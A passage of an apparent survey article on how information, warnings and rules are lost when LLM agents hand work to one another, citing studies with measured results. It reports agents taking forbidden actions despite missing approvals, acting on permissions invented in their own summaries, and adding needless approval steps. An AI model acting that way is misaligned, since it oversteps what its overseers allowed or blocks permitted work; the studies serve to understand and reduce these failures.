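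The benchmark grades only the prompts. Sun and colleagues did not run the roles that would have read them, so the results do not show how many of these omissions would have spoiled the final work. A role with access to the project's files might find the missing background itself.

### A missing field name

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured an omission that visibly affects the finished product. They asked seven models to build AI agents for business tasks, such as finding policy violations in documents. In their main set-up, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then hands the programming to a coding role. The coding role can open files in a shared workspace, but otherwise sees only what the orchestrator writes in each call.

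The finished agent receives documents as attachments, with the contents in a field named `file_data`. The orchestrator's own prompt includes this name. Its instructions for delegating call for clear descriptions and relevant context, but they don't require a word-for-word copy of the interface.

In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the coding role that the document text was whatever was in the input. The coding role had to guess and wrote a program that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished agent never received the contract it was supposed to review. It scored 0.37, while another build, whose orchestrator had mentioned decoding the "file data", scored 0.50.

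To count such cases, Srivastava and colleagues searched the code and messages of 292 builds for the literal field name, `file_data`. In 29 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name, but no call to the coding role contained it and the code never used it. Only three of the seven tasks involve attachments, and in those the rate was 23.0%. The document-review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. Its written specification does not mention `file_data`, though the one for a similar task on customer calls does, so the orchestrator had to carry the name over from its general instructions.

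Document-review builds with the loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The difference probably overstates the effect of the loss, because weaker models lost the name more often and would have scored lower anyway. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 attachment builds, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 18 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none. Coding tools in which the same agent reads the specification and writes the code give better evidence that the handoff caused the loss. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made 54 attachment builds that way, and all of them read the attachments.

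The 9.9% is a lower bound for two reasons. The search detects only exact field names, so it misses omitted customer answers and business rules, which have no fixed wording. The count also includes a failure among the coding role's mistakes if the orchestrator passed on the name only after that role had written the program.

### Warnings that no longer stop anyone

A message can also repeat a warning but make it sound unimportant. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind PerspectiveGap) gives the example of a user who wants to send a redacted summary to an outside party before a deadline. A reviewer role finds that sending it requires a security approval, which is missing. The role that writes the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The executor, which can read the handoff but not the policy, acknowledges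 that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

They say a warning needs both *semantic availability*, meaning the information is still there to read, and *operational preservation*, meaning it still limits what the next role may do. The executor in the example had the information but treated it as a remark.

Their experiment had three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified the problem, which it did correctly in all 1,296 runs. A second call wrote the handoff, and an executor then chose an action from a list. The permissions never changed, so any difference in the executor's choice came from the handoff. In the control runs, the handoff carried the blocker in its original form. In the others, the writer worked under one of five transformations:

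- **Compression:** the writer shortens the record.
- **Convergence:** earlier messages repeat that everyone agrees or that the risk is low.
- **Plan assimilation:** a plan or deadline comes before the blocker, which then looks like a change to work already under way.
- **Ownership deferral:** the writer leaves the missing approval for somebody downstream to deal with.
- **Precedent substitution:** a similar case that went ahead before takes the place of a current approval.

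The table gives results for the controls and the main versions of each transformation. A blocker counts as weakened if the handoff dropped it, postponed it or turned it into a caveat.

| Handoff | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept a fixed schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Convergence, repeated low-risk remarks | 76.4% | 33.3% |
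| Convergence, apparent consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Ownership deferral led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as multi-step compression, although compression weakened more blockers. A vague note that somebody should check the approval seems to make the executor more likely to go ahead.

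Sun and colleagues also restored one piece of the blocker at a time. With damaged handoffs, the executor took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding the unmet condition, such as a missing approval, lowered this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label lowered it to 0%. This is the clearest evidence for their distinction, since executors mostly went ahead even when the handoff included the unmet condition.

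An executor can take the right action even when the handoff is bad. On one set of damaged handoffs, executors took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. A prompt telling them to check for visible authorisation cut this to 1.6%, although the blocker was still inactive in 95.3% of the handoffs. Any later role working from the same text without such a prompt would face the original risk.

These percentages depend on choices in the experiment. The executor had standard instructions to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as non-binding, so a more cautious executor would take fewer forbidden actions. The writers also worked under deliberate pressure, so the rates measure what such pressure can do, not how often ordinary pipelines lose a warning. Models also differed widely. Over all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never took a forbidden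 action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro without its thinking mode weakened 70.4% and took forbidden actions in 43.1% of runs.

### Facts that lose their conditions

Rules can disappear without any such pressure. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each mixes facts the next role needs with sensitive facts and rules about their use. For example, someone mentions an appointment with an immigration lawyer and asks that the coordinator be told only that they are unavailable. The rules include limits on who may see the information, bans on disclosure, notes that something is private, and hedges such as "not confirmed".

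Models turned each scenario into a handoff under five conditions: free text, free text with a length cap, free text with an instruction to keep the rules, a template that separates facts from local context, and a schema with typed fields for each. An AI judge scored every fact and rule 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened, and 0 if it was absent. On a sample of 100 items, the judge's scores matched human labels 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues then repeated the measurement on 493 records of agents' tool calls from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy dataset. The table shows the average score for the rules.

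| Handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Free text, length cap | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Free text, told to keep rules | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Schema | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 | not tested |

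The facts scored at least 0.95 in every cell. The judge found that, with a 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the rules were missing altogether, but no needed facts were.

The high scores in the first three columns are less reassuring than they look. The scenarios average only 29 words, and GPT-5-mini's free-text handoffs were about three times as long, so the model did not have to drop anything. On the PrivacyLens records, free-text handoffs were more like summaries, about 45% shorter than the originals, and the rules survived much less well. The PrivacyLens column is probably the better guide to real pipelines, although its records come from single agents and are partly synthetic.

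When the writer had to cut, the template kept the most rules on the PrivacyLens records, followed by the schema and then the instruction to keep the rules. All three did much better than free text. But keeping a rule in the handoff did not reliably protect the secret. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave handoffs to a downstream role that had to write for an audience, and counted how many of its outputs contained the sensitive fact. For GPT-5-mini, 8 of 48 outputs contained it after free text, 10 after the instruction, 9 after the template, and 11 after a schema designed to be safe. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the counts were 9, 10, 8 and 6, in the same order. No format gave a clear improvement for both models. Schemas can even make leaks more likely by giving the sensitive fact its own field.

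The wording of the rule mattered far more. When the message contained the secret and no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" reduced this to 35, asking the model to please consider not disclosing the fact reduced it to 6, and stating plainly that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2. So a summariser that softens a confidentiality rule into general advice to be careful does nearly as much damage as one that deletes it.

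Some kinds of rule are lost more easily than others. Under the 25-word limit, audience restrictions scored about 0.8 with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Hedges scored 0.48 and 0.38 respectively, and notes that something came from a private conversation scored 0.29 and 0.08. Losing hedges matters in question answering as well as in privacy. Suppose passage 5 in the lighthouse example reads, "Varga is thought to have studied in Graz, though no record survives." If the summariser writes "Varga studied in Graz", the answerer gets no sign that the claim is uncertain or that another search is needed. Exact match would still count the run as a success if "Graz" is the reference answer.

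### Rules and permissions that the writer made up

Writers can also invent rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studies agents that run out of context, summarize their work, and continue from the summary after the program drops the history. The same model writes and reads the summary, but the reader has only the summary and the system prompt, so this is also a handoff. Chu cites an OpenAI report of a training case in which a model obeyed restrictions it had invented in its own summary.

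In Chu's tasks, agents edit records, publish reports or change code, and a ledger specifies which actions they may take and which need approval. Two AI readers compared suspicious summaries with the ledger, and Chu counted only the errors that both confirmed.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 1,044 | 1,094 |
| Restriction that the record does not support | 1.2% | 2.4% |
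| Permission that the record does not support | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did. Larger models from the same two families were not clearly better. Qwen3-235B invented restrictions in 1.7% of its summaries and permissions in 0.9%, while gpt-oss-120b invented them in 1.3% and 0.2%.

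One agent tried to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", which the system rejected as an invalid target. The agent's summary then listed explicit approval as a next step, although publishing to the correct target, `release-notes`, required no approval. In another case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the model renamed the folder in two of four runs that continued from that summary.

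To measure the effect of these sentences, Chu restarted each run from the point of the summary, replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and let the model continue. Removing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled those runs after seeing the results, and in a later set of 48 runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11. When the model had the full history instead of a summary, it took no unauthorised actions in the 120 runs and 4 in the 48.

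Removing false restrictions had a much smaller effect. In Chu's preplanned test, the model asked for needless or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stating the true permission, including the correct target, lowered the number to 43. In many runs, the model had asked about the wrong target, and deleting the false rule did not supply the right one.

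Many of the invented restrictions probably began before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already guessed in its reasoning that a permitted action might need approval. The system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval", which Chu replaced with an instruction that an action needs approval only when the task's rules or the user have asked for it. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents still asked for approvals that the ledger required in 2,199 of 3,840 runs, compared with 2,205 before. The new instruction was accurate in all of these tasks because the rules or the request named every approval. In an organisation where some requirements are unwritten, it could lead an agent to skip a required approval.

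### Why do writers choose badly?

Writers seem to keep what would look important to anyone, such as names, times and decisions, and drop what matters only to a particular reader. A coder needs the exact field name, but it looks like a detail to an orchestrator describing a project. PerspectiveGap's distractor shows the same weakness in what writers include. The models passed their own prompt-writing advice on to roles that had no use for it about seven times in every ten scenarios. Some also put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the reader would see it only after opening the file.

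Models that are better at other tasks do not always make better choices about what to put in each role's prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 35.7% of PerspectiveGap's scenarios, far fewer than the older GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, passed 13.9%. Sun, Ren and colleagues also had three small models write out what each role needed, and why, before composing the prompts. This did not help any of them pass more scenarios. But all three had passed almost none to begin with, so the test is weak evidence about whether this would help a stronger model.

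Marking rules as important did not reliably keep them in summaries. Wang and colleagues tested whether models drop rules because they mistake them for side remarks. They changed the label on the same rules from "context" to "instructions" before asking for a short summary. The scores for the rules moved by at most 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down, while the models still kept nearly all the facts. Models may therefore pass on what is important to a general reader.

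## What happens to information over several handoffs?

A fact is more likely to be lost in a longer pipeline. Suppose the lighthouse pipeline has six roles, and each of its five handoffs keeps "Varga studied in Graz" with probability 0.9. If the handoffs are independent, the fact reaches the last role with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With a survival rate of *p* per handoff, the probability over *N* handoffs is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, the same calculation as for the hops of a question. The formula also applies to whole runs. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), if each step is correct 99% of the time, a run has less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 69 steps.

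The formula assumes that a missing fact never comes back. Suppose instead that a role without the fact finds it again 30% of the time, for example by repeating the search. If *s*<sub>n</sub> is the chance that the fact is present after *n* handoffs, then

*s*<sub>n+1</sub> = 0.9 *s*<sub>n</sub> + 0.3 (1 − *s*<sub>n</sub>).

After five handoffs the chance is 77%, and it levels off at 75% as the pipeline gets longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a similar model, in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. How long a run lasts before failing depends mainly on how often the system detects and repairs contamination.

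The formula also assumes that losses at each handoff are independent. If summarisers always drop one kind of fact, which makes up a tenth of the total, and always keep the rest, the same 90% of facts survive whether there is one handoff or five. Dependence can also increase losses when one error leads to another. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

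### Can later roles repair earlier errors?

A role can restore a missing fact only from something other than the message, such as the original question, a new search or what the model learned in training. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a version of this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *M*<sub>0</sub> the original evidence and *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>L</sub> the successive messages. For an ideal reader, the handoffs add this much uncertainty about the answer:

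*I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>0</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>1</sub> | *M*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>L−1</sub> | *M*<sub>L</sub>).

Each term is the information about the answer lost between one message and the next. No term can be negative, so a chain without new evidence cannot gain information. Real models do not always use all the information in a message, so a later role may still do better by reasoning more carefully about the same message.

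The March 2026 version of their paper also tested chains of GPT-4.1-mini on 200 multiple-choice questions. A single call got 90.7% right. Chains of two, three and five roles got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, where guessing would get 25%. Only the first role saw the question, and its prompt told it to analyse the question without answering it, so a chain could fail because the analysis never listed the answer options. On a set of 50 questions, three-role chains got 75.2% right when the roles passed on a probability for each option, compared with 58.1% when they passed on prose. The October 2026 version leaves this experiment out.

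In Barrak's pipelines, every role saw the question. The planner proposed an answer, the executor saw that answer while solving the question, and the critic reviewed both of their answers. The multiple-choice questions came from AGIEval (school and university entrance exams), LogiQA (logic) and PythonIO (programming). Barrak tested eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

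The planner's error rate depended heavily on the model. On AGIEval it was 7.4% for Gemini, 13.4% for Claude and 40.5% for GPT-4o. Barrak also reports how often later roles repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Those rates are shares of all questions, including the many with nothing to repair, and although the paper calls them aggregated, they match the AGIEval results exactly. Converting them back into counts over the eight pipelines gives this:

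| Role | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers afterwards, out of 2,104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The executor and the critic each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received and made around 1% of the right ones wrong. Of the 228 answers that were wrong at the end, at least 198 had been wrong since the planner's step. The later roles helped, but the critic failed to correct most of the planner's errors that the executor had left uncorrected.

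Barrak's conclusion that Gemini is a weak corrector rests on an unfair comparison. As executors, Gemini repaired 1.3% of answers and Claude repaired 10.0%, but Gemini had fewer errors to repair. It followed only Claude or another copy of Gemini, while one of Claude's three pipelines used GPT-4o, the weakest planner.

Barrak also compared simple pipelines, which pass each answer straight on, with "accountable" ones, which validate every role's output, pass it on in a consistent format and record what each role did. The accountable design raised accuracy on PythonIO from 61.4% to 97.6% with Claude in all three roles, and on AGIEval from 57.4% to 77.2% with GPT-4o in all three. On LogiQA, no combination in the paper's table gained more than 4 points.

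Most of the 36-point gain probably came from how the accountable version prompted the first role or read its answer, rather than from the structured handoffs that Barrak credits. On PythonIO, Claude's answers as planner in the accountable pipelines were already 96.1% correct before any handoff, while Claude working alone scored 53.5%. The accountable pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single call, and the median response time rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest settings to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest.

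Errors get harder to fix when later roles cannot see the source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracks false claims through pipelines that work with financial figures. The chance that a false claim passes the next handoff unnoticed rose from 24.6% early in the pipeline to 89.3% at the end. Checking the final output reduced the share of false claims that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier roles had already removed the details needed to check the claims when they rewrote the text.

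### Copying and editing a text many times

The best-known experiments on repeated generation resemble the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. Translating through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B had changed the lorry to a bus and the pounds to dollars by the tenth round. By the hundredth, the story was about a small car receiving compensation after a collision with a rock.

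Translating through French caused much less damage than translating through Thai. In the hardest set-up, each round ran through four other languages, with two models taking turns at random. After ten rounds, a judge model found only about 5% of the original facts intact, but those rounds involved 50 translations, far more than the number of handoffs in most pipelines. Near temperature 0, accuracy in a French chain fell slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed level, which is consistent with vulnerable facts disappearing early and the rest surviving. Stricter prompts also helped. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were translating, so larger models or summarisers may behave differently.

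*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) later found almost no loss with a stronger model. The test used briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. Each role rewrote the whole brief from the previous role's version alone, for six rewrites in total. With DeepSeek-v4-flash in every role, a reader of the last message could still answer at least 97.3% of the questions about the facts in each of the five message formats. In every format except free prose, most of the small loss occurred in the first rewrite. Adding an analysis task at every handoff made the messages 24–53% longer but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

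Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse, ending between 61% and 82% depending on the format. Prose with an instruction to keep every fact scored 96% after the first handoff and 82% after the sixth. A fixed JSON schema scored 80% and 75% at the same points. The model lost more facts when converting the brief into JSON, but it kept the remaining ones better. A single survival rate *p* describes neither format well.

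Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one in the third message of the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. It had no measurable effect on the other eleven facts, but this is a mild test of whether errors spread, because nothing else in the brief depended on the name. The study's other results also come from conditions that favour pipelines, since the roles had instructions to keep everything, whereas a summariser has to choose what to drop.

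Frontier models lose more information when each step has to transform the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, collected real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting ledgers and film subtitles. In separate calls, a model made an edit and then undid it, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per category and merging the files again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost about 25% of the content on average.

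The average score declines smoothly, but individual runs tend to fall in sudden drops. About 80% of the total decline came from rounds in which the score fell by at least 10 points. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such drop. A developer who tries a chain a few times could easily see only runs without one.

Content loss also slows as edits accumulate. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 edits and 58.7% after 100. At the rate of the first 20 edits, it would have ended near 21%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it, and a changed figure is harder for a later role to notice than a missing one.

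### Passing on what an agent has worked out

In the copying and editing experiments, the information was in the source text from the start. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied knowledge that agents had to discover. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one further move before pressing it. The agent starts without knowing the rules or the goal.

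A *life* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a fatal rule or runs out of moves. Its score is the highest of five marks that the agent reaches. Each life starts from a different layout, so a memorised route is useless and only the rules carry over. Each world's rules fit into a short message. Given a designer's note of at most 300 characters, each of the six models averaged at least 4.6 marks.

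Liu then compared two ways of learning a world without the designer's note. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent passed the next only a note of at most 300 characters. The table gives average marks, which for the chain and the single agent cover only lives 5 to 8.

| Model | No information | Chain with notes | One agent, full history | Share of the gain lost |
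|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, gained 2.45 marks from its full history (4.41 − 1.96). The chain gained 0.64 marks less, so 26% of the gain did not pass through the notes. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, the chain matched a single agent after 2.5 and 3 lives.

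The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: a new agent plays each life, the note is short, and each writer sees only the previous note and its own life. Liu ran two more chains to separate these effects. In the *record relay*, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the *compaction relay*, each agent played from a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record. If *M* is the single agent's score, *F* the record relay's, *C* the compaction relay's and *R* the ordinary chain's, then

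*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The loss over several handoffs has three parts, which come from changing agents, compressing once, and compressing repeatedly. Liu measured all three for three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Model | Total loss, in marks | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
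| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing agents did little or no harm, and Astra's new agents did slightly better than the one that had played every life. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for the weaker Terra, without making the note longer for Astra or Sol. For Terra, compressing once did as much harm as compressing repeatedly.

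Picking each model's ten worst worlds probably exaggerates the effect, because some of those worlds will have had unlucky chains. Across all 56 worlds, reading the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or about 61%. Across the 29 worlds tested for Astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

Changing the instructions hardly helped. Sol's chain scored 1.65 on its ten worst worlds with the plain request for a note, 1.98 when the writer had to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters raised the plain request's score to 3.83, slightly above the compaction relay's 3.47 with 300 characters. Liu thinks a longer note has room for raw observations that a later agent can interpret.

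Another model checked the notes against each world's list of rules. Sol's notes stated 30% of the rules correctly after the first life and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. A correct rule was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, close to the 90% assumed for the lighthouse pipeline. A missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. With those two rates, the recovery formula levels off at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, fairly close to the observed 50%. The chains kept most of their correct rules but were slow to add rules that no earlier agent had written down.

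Liu's explanation is that when a rule takes several lives to work out, the first agents have only scattered observations. The writer doesn't know which of them matter and leaves them out, so the next agent cannot combine them with its own. The results by difficulty fit this explanation. Sol lost only 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 on worlds that it solved after the fourth life or not at all.

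This limits how far the percentages apply to a pipeline that answers questions. "Varga studied in Graz" is a complete fact in passage 5, and a role can copy it without understanding anything else. The nearest equivalent to Liu's worlds is the earlier case of a summariser that reads passage 5 before the pipeline has established that Varga designed the lighthouse. The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

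### Summaries built on summaries

A single agent that repeatedly continues from its own summaries also forms a chain. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), deployed agents build each new summary on the previous one, and each pass can only discard more information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a sudden loss of this kind, which it calls *context collapse*. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, a model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. Once the notes grew long, it tended to replace them with a much shorter version, and its performance dropped sharply.

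However, repeated summaries do not always lower scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) grouped runs by how many times the agent had summarised its context. Accuracy was unrelated to that number for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 maintained its accuracy after 16 or more summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy declined from about eight summaries onward and was roughly 0.10 below the task average at 16 or more.

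A coding agent can keep its score over several handoffs while losing track of the user's restrictions. It can reopen its files and run the program again, which often recovers what a summary dropped and is one likely reason its score holds up. The restrictions, however, may exist only in the original request. On the benchmark ProgramBench, summaries left out more of the task's constraints as the number of summaries grew.

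## What can be fixed without retraining the models?

Developers can change most of a pipeline without retraining the models. Enforced schemas, notes written from the full record, and messages that begin with the reader's question each reduce one kind of loss. Developers can also choose how much of the earlier work to hand over. A coding role can reopen the files, so the smallest handoff passes on only the workspace.

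KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work that leaves for the next role. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub in which a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. An agent running the open model Qwen3.6-27B started on 75 of them. A program interrupted it at fixed moments, such as its first edit or its first test result, which produced 181 partly finished repositories. A second agent took over each one with the original task and one of four handoffs:

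- **Workspace only:** the files as the first agent left them.
- **Raw trace:** the files and the complete log of commands, outputs and edits.
- **Free notes:** the files and a prose summary of the log.
- **Structured notes:** the files and a form with fixed fields, including the changed files, the latest test command, what is still uncertain and what may need undoing.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, which are the agent's actions and the tool results.

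| Handoff | First prompt, in characters | Qwen takes over | Gemma 4 31B takes over | Devstral Small 2 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | 7,200 | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw trace | 87,000 | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free notes | 9,800 | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

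Every kind of history reduced the total text that the second agent read during a run, by 42% to 63%. Even the raw trace did so, although its first prompt is twelve times as long, because the agent no longer has to repeat the first agent's searches and tests. The drop in events is smaller when each run is matched to the workspace-only run from the same starting point. Qwen's median with structured notes is 44% lower, but the matched reduction is 24% to 34%. For Gemma, the matched reduction is 1% to 18%.

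The results for solve rates are less clear. The raw trace raised them by more than chance would explain for all three models, but notes did so only for Devstral. For every model, the rates with free and structured notes were within about a point of each other, so a fixed template made little difference to whether the next agent solved the task.

Giving the second agent the first agent's history probably helps partly by stopping it from undoing good work. In 61 of the 181 repositories, the first agent had already fixed the issue. With only the workspace, each model solved between 15 and 26 of the 110 incomplete repositories. Devstral solved 62 in total this way, so at most 47 came from the rest, and it must have broken at least 14 of the 61 working fixes. History also helped when the first agent had just edited the code in response to a failed test. The files don't show which test failed or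 why the edit followed, and adding that context raised solve rates by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral.

### When the next model is stronger or weaker

The models in that experiment were all open and roughly similar in size. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied switches between a cheap model and an expensive one on the same benchmark. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models in both directions at seven points in a run, for a total of 58,000 runs. The edited files always stayed in place after the switch. The table shows the pass rate and the cost per task, which includes the cost of the work before the switch.

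| What the new model receives | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
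| *Cheap model alone* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| *Expensive model alone* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

Strong models did better without the weak model's history, by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, while weak models did worse without the strong model's history, by 4.7 and 5.6 points. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model can get stuck on the weak model's mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that agents do better when a program blanks out the previous agents' answers. The suggestion would also explain why the raw trace helped in the first experiment, where the agent taking over was not much better than the one that wrote the trace.

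Passing on the full history can also waste money. Switching from Haiku to Opus this way cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and solved fewer tasks. Throwing away Haiku's work at the switch and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 in total and solved 79.2% of tasks. After the switch, each call to Opus cost 2.2 times as much with the full history in its context as with Haiku's summary.

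For the Claude pair, summaries written by the outgoing model led to more solved tasks than summaries written by the incoming model, by 2.2 points when Haiku handed over to Opus and 3.0 points when Opus handed over to Haiku. For the GPT pair, it made no measurable difference which model wrote the summary. Having the outgoing model write it seems a sensible default, though Ganz and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task. It also costs less when a cheap model hands over to an expensive one, because the expensive model never has to read the log. Ganz and colleagues also tried telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, which raised its pass rate by only about one point.

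These results depend on the files, which hold the earlier work. A pipeline that answers questions usually has no such workspace, so "files only" would mean starting again. Ganz and colleagues also tried full-history switches on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches. Switching from Luna to Sol closed 96% of the quality gap between them, far more than in coding. But it saved Sol only about three of its 33 steps and cost more than discarding Luna's work.

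### Share everything, or split the work?

Developers of commercial agents have argued about the same choice. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published on 12 June 2025 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advises sharing full traces between agents and ruling out by default any design that does not. In its example, one agent builds the background for a Flappy Bird clone and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands and draws something like Super Mario. Copying the user's request to both agents would help, but the bird and background could still clash in style, because each agent makes choices that the other never sees. Yan recommends a single agent that does everything in order, with a separate model to compress the history if the task is very long.

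Yan also describes a sequential handoff that developers had mostly abandoned by then. Large models in 2024 were bad at writing edits in the required format, so they described each change in words and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. Coding agents now more often use one model to both decide on the edit and make it.

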